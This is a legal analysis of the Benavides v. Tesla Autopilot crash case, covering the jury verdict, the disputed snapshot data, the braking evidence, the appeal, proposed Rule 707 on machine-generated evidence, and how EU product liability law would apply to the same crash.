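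Beth Bloom, the federal judge in southern Florida who presided over the case, set out the undisputed facts in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car had detected the stop sign, the line painted at the junction, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It did not warn McGee about any of them or apply its emergency brakes, although its warning and emergency braking systems could both operate at up to 90 mph. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot switched off with a visual alert and recorded no cause.

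Benavides Leon's family and Angulo made four claims against Tesla. Before trial, Bloom rejected the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, according to Fortune (2025). She let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead, along with a request for punitive damages, as Carrier Management (2025) reported. A manufacturing claim would have required evidence that McGee's car didn't work as Tesla intended, while a design claim can succeed even if the car worked as intended.

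In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. This time the victims were bystanders. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%:

| | Full amount | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
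| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla had turned down their offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported.

Tesla asked Bloom to set aside the verdict, but she refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, as did several business groups. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

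### A file that Tesla could not find

When a Tesla crashes, its computer packs video, sensor readings and other data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Electrek (2025), a news site that worked from the trial transcripts, reports that this car uploaded its snapshot about three minutes after the crash. The car then marked its copy for deletion.

The plaintiffs asked for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers, found video from the front camera and some logs, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker known as greentheonly opened a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents and found the data within minutes. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received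 the snapshot moments after the crash.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence and trying to destroy it. They asked Bloom to enter judgment against the company, or at least to treat the defect as proven. She refused both requests in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). She found that Tesla had been negligent in failing to find the data, but she was not persuaded that it had "willfully withheld information" or tried to destroy any. The plaintiffs also had three months left to use the data before trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analysing it.

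Her decision doesn't fully clear Tesla, because the standard for proving bad faith was exceptionally high. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, an Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety.

Some press coverage makes the finding sound harsher than it was. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. An earlier Electrek article shows that the order came from a different judge, Michael Robinson, in another Florida lawsuit.

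### What the recording showed

The hacker used the snapshot to make a video of the crash with the car's detections marked on it, and the plaintiffs played it to the jury. In one frame the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away, and in a later frame a pedestrian about 116 feet away. Its planned path ran straight through where the couple stood. The plaintiffs also claimed, based on separate log data, that the car's radar had picked up the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away.

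Which distance is right makes a great difference to the case. At 62 mph a car covers 91 feet a second, and with hard braking (8 m/s²) it needs about 158 feet to stop:

| Detection | Distance | Time to impact | If the car had braked fully at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, as the plaintiffs claimed | Over 350 feet | 3.8 seconds | It stops with more than 190 feet to spare |
| Vehicle, in the video | 170 feet | 1.9 seconds | It stops with about 12 feet to spare |
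| Pedestrian, in the video | 116 feet | 1.3 seconds | It hits at about 32 mph |

No car reaches full braking instantly, and with a half-second delay, a car that reacted at 170 feet would still have hit the Tahoe at about 28 mph. The video alone is therefore fairly weak evidence that the brakes could have prevented the crash, though slower impacts are usually less deadly. The radar figure would be much stronger evidence, provided the software could detect from the radar that the object was in the car's path.

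Both sides thought the video helped them. Tesla's lawyer told the jury it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. These readings are compatible, and a jury that accepted both could reasonably have divided the fault.

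The video could not show why the car didn't brake. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, thought the likely reasons were the angle of the Tahoe, visual noise, the lighting, missing information about lanes and free space, and the car's speed. He didn't establish which mattered, and he never said conclusively that the emergency brakes should have engaged.

In Tempe, by comparison, investigators could match each label in the log to a rule in the software. But Bloom did not need that much detail to let Moore testify. Tesla had argued that it never designed the system to prevent this sort of collision. Bloom replied that this was why Moore called the design defective, so his uncertainty about the cause of the braking failure was not material to whether the jury could hear him. Under one of Florida's tests for a defect, the plaintiffs had to show that the car was less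 safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which depended more on what the car did than on why it did it.

### Strikeouts, roads and advertising

Autopilot measured the force of McGee's hands on the steering wheel to check whether he was paying attention. If he ignored repeated warnings, it locked him out for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. He had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot, on average within two and a half minutes. On the night of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

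Moore argued that a one-week suspension would have kept Autopilot off that night or made McGee more careful. He relied partly on informal conversations with Tesla owners, which is weak evidence. But Bloom pointed out that Tesla had since introduced such a suspension itself and could hardly argue that it had done so without considering safety.

The evidence about the road was simpler. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, to "highways and limited-access roads". Card Sound Road has cross traffic, pedestrians and no central divider. Tesla still let drivers use Autopilot there, although the car could identify the type of road from its GPS and had a setting that made Autosteer unavailable. After an earlier Tesla crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla never responded to the NTSB's report.

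The advertising evidence is the hardest to connect to the crash. Tesla claimed in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. US regulators later concluded that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much. But there was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, and he didn't think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase. He did say he had believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, Bloom also criticised the plaintiffs for quoting some statements misleadingly out of context.

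To prove all this, the plaintiffs needed Tesla's manual, its public statements and a count of warnings from the car's log. The log gave them some of the system's data, but they could read it without interpreting a neural network.

Bloom let the expert, Moore, testify without fully explaining the software's behaviour, but she required him to explain his own conclusions. She excluded his opinions that Tesla had trained owners inadequately and that using unfinished "beta" software created a significant risk, because he hadn't explained how he reached them.

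### Tesla's defence

In its request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) blames the crash entirely on McGee, because he was speeding, had taken his eyes off the road to look for his phone, and had his foot on the accelerator. About 66 seconds before the impact, the dashboard had warned him that cruise control would not brake. He told the emergency operator afterwards that he hadn't been looking, and he accepted that stopping at signs was his job.

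McGee's use of the accelerator is a good defense against the claim that the car should have braked. Autopilot alone would have kept to 45 mph, and at that speed the car would have needed only about 83 feet to stop. But the two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had switched off automatic braking. They agreed that Autopilot was still partly engaged, because McGee had not pressed the pedal more than 20% of the way down.

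It is a weaker answer to the evidence about strikeouts and the road. If Autopilot had been unavailable, McGee would have had to steer the car himself, and a person who is steering has more reason to look up. But the plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone anyway, and drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign. No explanation of the software could show how McGee would have behaved without it.

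Tesla's other main argument is that no car in the world could have prevented the crash in 2019. Florida law judges a design by what was known and feasible when the maker built the product. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists three features that the plaintiffs said were missing: a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to monitor them, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber argues that these features weren't standard at the time and that the third would have caused more braking for hazards that weren't there.

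That is a serious objection to the third feature, as Uber's trouble with false alarms illustrates. It is less convincing for the first, because the plaintiffs had evidence that General Motors and Ford already restricted where their systems worked. Tesla replied that those systems needed tighter limits because they let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Tesla also stresses that no car in 2019 had all three features, but the plaintiffs could win if lacking any one of them made the car defective and helped cause the harm.

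Tesla says it should at least get a new trial. It argues that evidence about the missing data, Musk's predictions and other Autopilot crashes inflamed the jury and had little to do with the crash on Card Sound Road. It also says a new trial is necessary if even one of the theories put to the jury lacks enough evidence. The record of what the car detected may have mattered less to the outcome than the story of how the plaintiffs got it, but the verdict doesn't show which mattered more.

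Tesla has the most to gain from challenging the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law group, points out that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, while punitive damages require very serious fault. It also cites a 2025 Florida appeal decision that rejected punitive damages in a similar Autopilot case. If the Eleventh Circuit allows punitive damages, Tesla wants it to apply Florida's limit of three times compensation, which would cut the total from $243 million to about $170 million. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the same amount as compensation, which would cut the total to about $85 million.

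### The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence

Bloom applied Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence to decide what the experts could tell the jury. The side that calls an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably.

A proposed Rule 707 would extend these requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a witness. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. The Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court would both have to approve it, and Congress would then have at least seven months to object, so it could not take effect before December 2027.

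Rule 707 would probably have changed little in *Benavides*, because the plaintiffs had an expert to explain the car's data. It would matter more if a party gave the jury a crash reconstruction written by a language model, or a chart of influential inputs, with nobody to cross-examine. The purpose of the evidence could matter too. The plaintiffs used the car's "pedestrian" detection to show what the software had registered. If someone used it to prove that a pedestrian was there, the court would need to know how often the software was wrong.

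The proposal doesn't require a system to be explainable. A party could use error rates from tests on similar cases to try to show that a system is reliable, even if nobody could say how the system reached its answer. A party that offered an explanation as evidence would also need to show that the method that produced the explanation was reliable.

### The same crash under EU law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies from 9 December 2026, doesn't cover cars as old as McGee's. Suppose a maker sells an identical car in the EU in 2027 and the same crash happens there.

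Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how the maker presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and any safety recall. The name "Autopilot", the manual's warnings and McGee's habit of restarting the system would therefore be relevant.

The family would begin with Article 9, which lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal once the claimants have presented enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an accessible, understandable form. The plaintiffs in Florida complained that Tesla had supplied data in an unusable format, and a European court could have asked for something like the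 annotated video instead.

The family must normally prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. But Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect if any of these conditions applies:

- the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires;
- the family shows that the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- the family shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

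The first condition is the most striking difference from the Florida case. Because Tesla hadn't acted in bad faith, Bloom refused to treat the defect as proven. Article 10 doesn't mention bad faith, so a maker that had the snapshot on its servers and negligently failed to find it could face a presumption of defect. The maker could rebut the presumption, or might avoid it if the file turned up before judgment, as Tesla's did before trial.

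The third condition would help the family less. A bottle that explodes in someone's hand has obviously malfunctioned, but a car that doesn't brake for a vehicle outside its lane may be working as its maker designed it. If so, the family would have to argue that the design itself was defective.

If claimants establish a defect and the harm is of a kind typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the harm. A collision with a parked vehicle is typical of a car that fails to brake for one, but less clearly typical of a car that lets an inattentive driver restart Autopilot.

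The court must also presume a defect, its link to the harm, or both if, even after disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult for the family to prove. The family still has to show that the defect or the link is likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. Claimants have to argue that the difficulty exists, but they don't have to explain how the system works to do so.

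The word "likely" is therefore crucial, and the directive leaves national courts to decide how much evidence it requires. In countries such as Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true, "likely" should be noticeably easier to satisfy than the ordinary standard. The presumption also gives makers a reason to provide good explanations, since clear logs would make it harder for a claimant to plead excessive difficulty.

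### What each side could bring

Overall performance figures could affect whether a defect seems likely. Tesla published figures that purported to show its cars were far safer with Autopilot than without it, but these would do little to rebut the family's claim if most of the miles were driven on motorways. Crash rates on unlit two-lane roads with junctions, compared with those of similar cars driven without the system, would help a maker more. The family could use the same comparison if it showed a higher crash rate with the system.

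Sorting past crashes by cause would help settle a dispute that the Florida case left open. Tesla objected that the other accidents the jury heard about were too different from McGee's. The family could answer by showing that several earlier crashes also involved a distracted driver, a road outside the manual's limits and no braking for a stationary vehicle. Tesla could reply that none of those drivers was pressing the accelerator.

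The most useful test would be to rerun the recorded crash in simulation, changing one input at a time. The maker could remove the pressure on the accelerator, turn the Tahoe to face the road or improve the lighting, which would also test some of Moore's suggested reasons. If the car braked as soon as the driver's foot came off the pedal, the maker would have good evidence that pressing the accelerator, rather than a detection fault, had prevented the braking. If it still didn't brake, the accelerator would be a weak explanation for the failure to brake. The family's expert would need the same software version to run the test independently.

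A model of the software's reasoning could combine these results into one explanation, for example that the software recognised the Tahoe but ruled out emergency braking because the Tahoe was not in the car's lane. The family could use that explanation to identify a specific design choice and propose an alternative. Tesla could use it to argue that the choice prevented dangerous false alarms, but would still need figures on how many it prevented, because a coherent reason for a design doesn't show that the design is safe.

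Even a perfect reconstruction showing that McGee was mostly at fault would not help the maker much. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution does not reduce a maker's liability to the victim, though the victim's own fault can. On the Florida jury's figures, the maker would owe all $129 million in compensation instead of $43 million, though it might recover some of that from McGee. European courts usually award far less, and the directive provides no punitive damages. To escape liability by blaming McGee, the maker would have to show that the design was not a cause at all.

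The argument that no other car had the missing features would also be weaker. The directive's defence for undiscoverable defects depends on the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, not on what other companies sold. A maker that warned in its own manual against using the system on such roads could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the danger.

### An explanation of the output itself

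Ljupcho Grozdanovski, a legal scholar at the University of Liège, argues that these rules are incomplete. *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* (2024) examined the directive while it was still a draft, along with a separate proposal on AI liability that the European Commission has since withdrawn. Grozdanovski found that the disclosure rules mainly help litigants check whether a company followed the required standards. Grozdanovski argues that a fair trial also requires an explanation of how the system worked and why it produced the harmful output, because without one the parties cannot properly understand what caused the harm or argue about it in court.

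*Benavides* is partly a counterexample, because the plaintiffs won without a confirmed explanation of why the car didn't brake. The EU's presumptions would have made winning easier. But the plaintiffs could rely on a manual that contradicted the product and a driver who had 23 strikeouts and was supposed to be watching the road. A pedestrian hit by a fully driverless car that had passed every required test would have much less to rely on.

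The argument is strongest when a maker tries to rebut a presumption. Suppose the maker tells the court that glare interfered with the camera and that no design could have handled it. A claimant who has only test certificates and technical documents cannot tell whether this is true. The AI Act's right to an explanation, which helps people affected by decisions such as credit refusals, wouldn't cover a car's failure to brake.

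Article 9 may not provide the missing explanation either, because it covers only evidence at the maker's disposal. Under the preamble, this evidence includes documents the maker can create by compiling or classifying what it already has, such as a timeline of detections. It is less clear whether a court could order the maker to run new experiments on its software. Courts could partly meet Grozdanovski's demand by giving an independent expert the recorded data and the version of the software that was driving.
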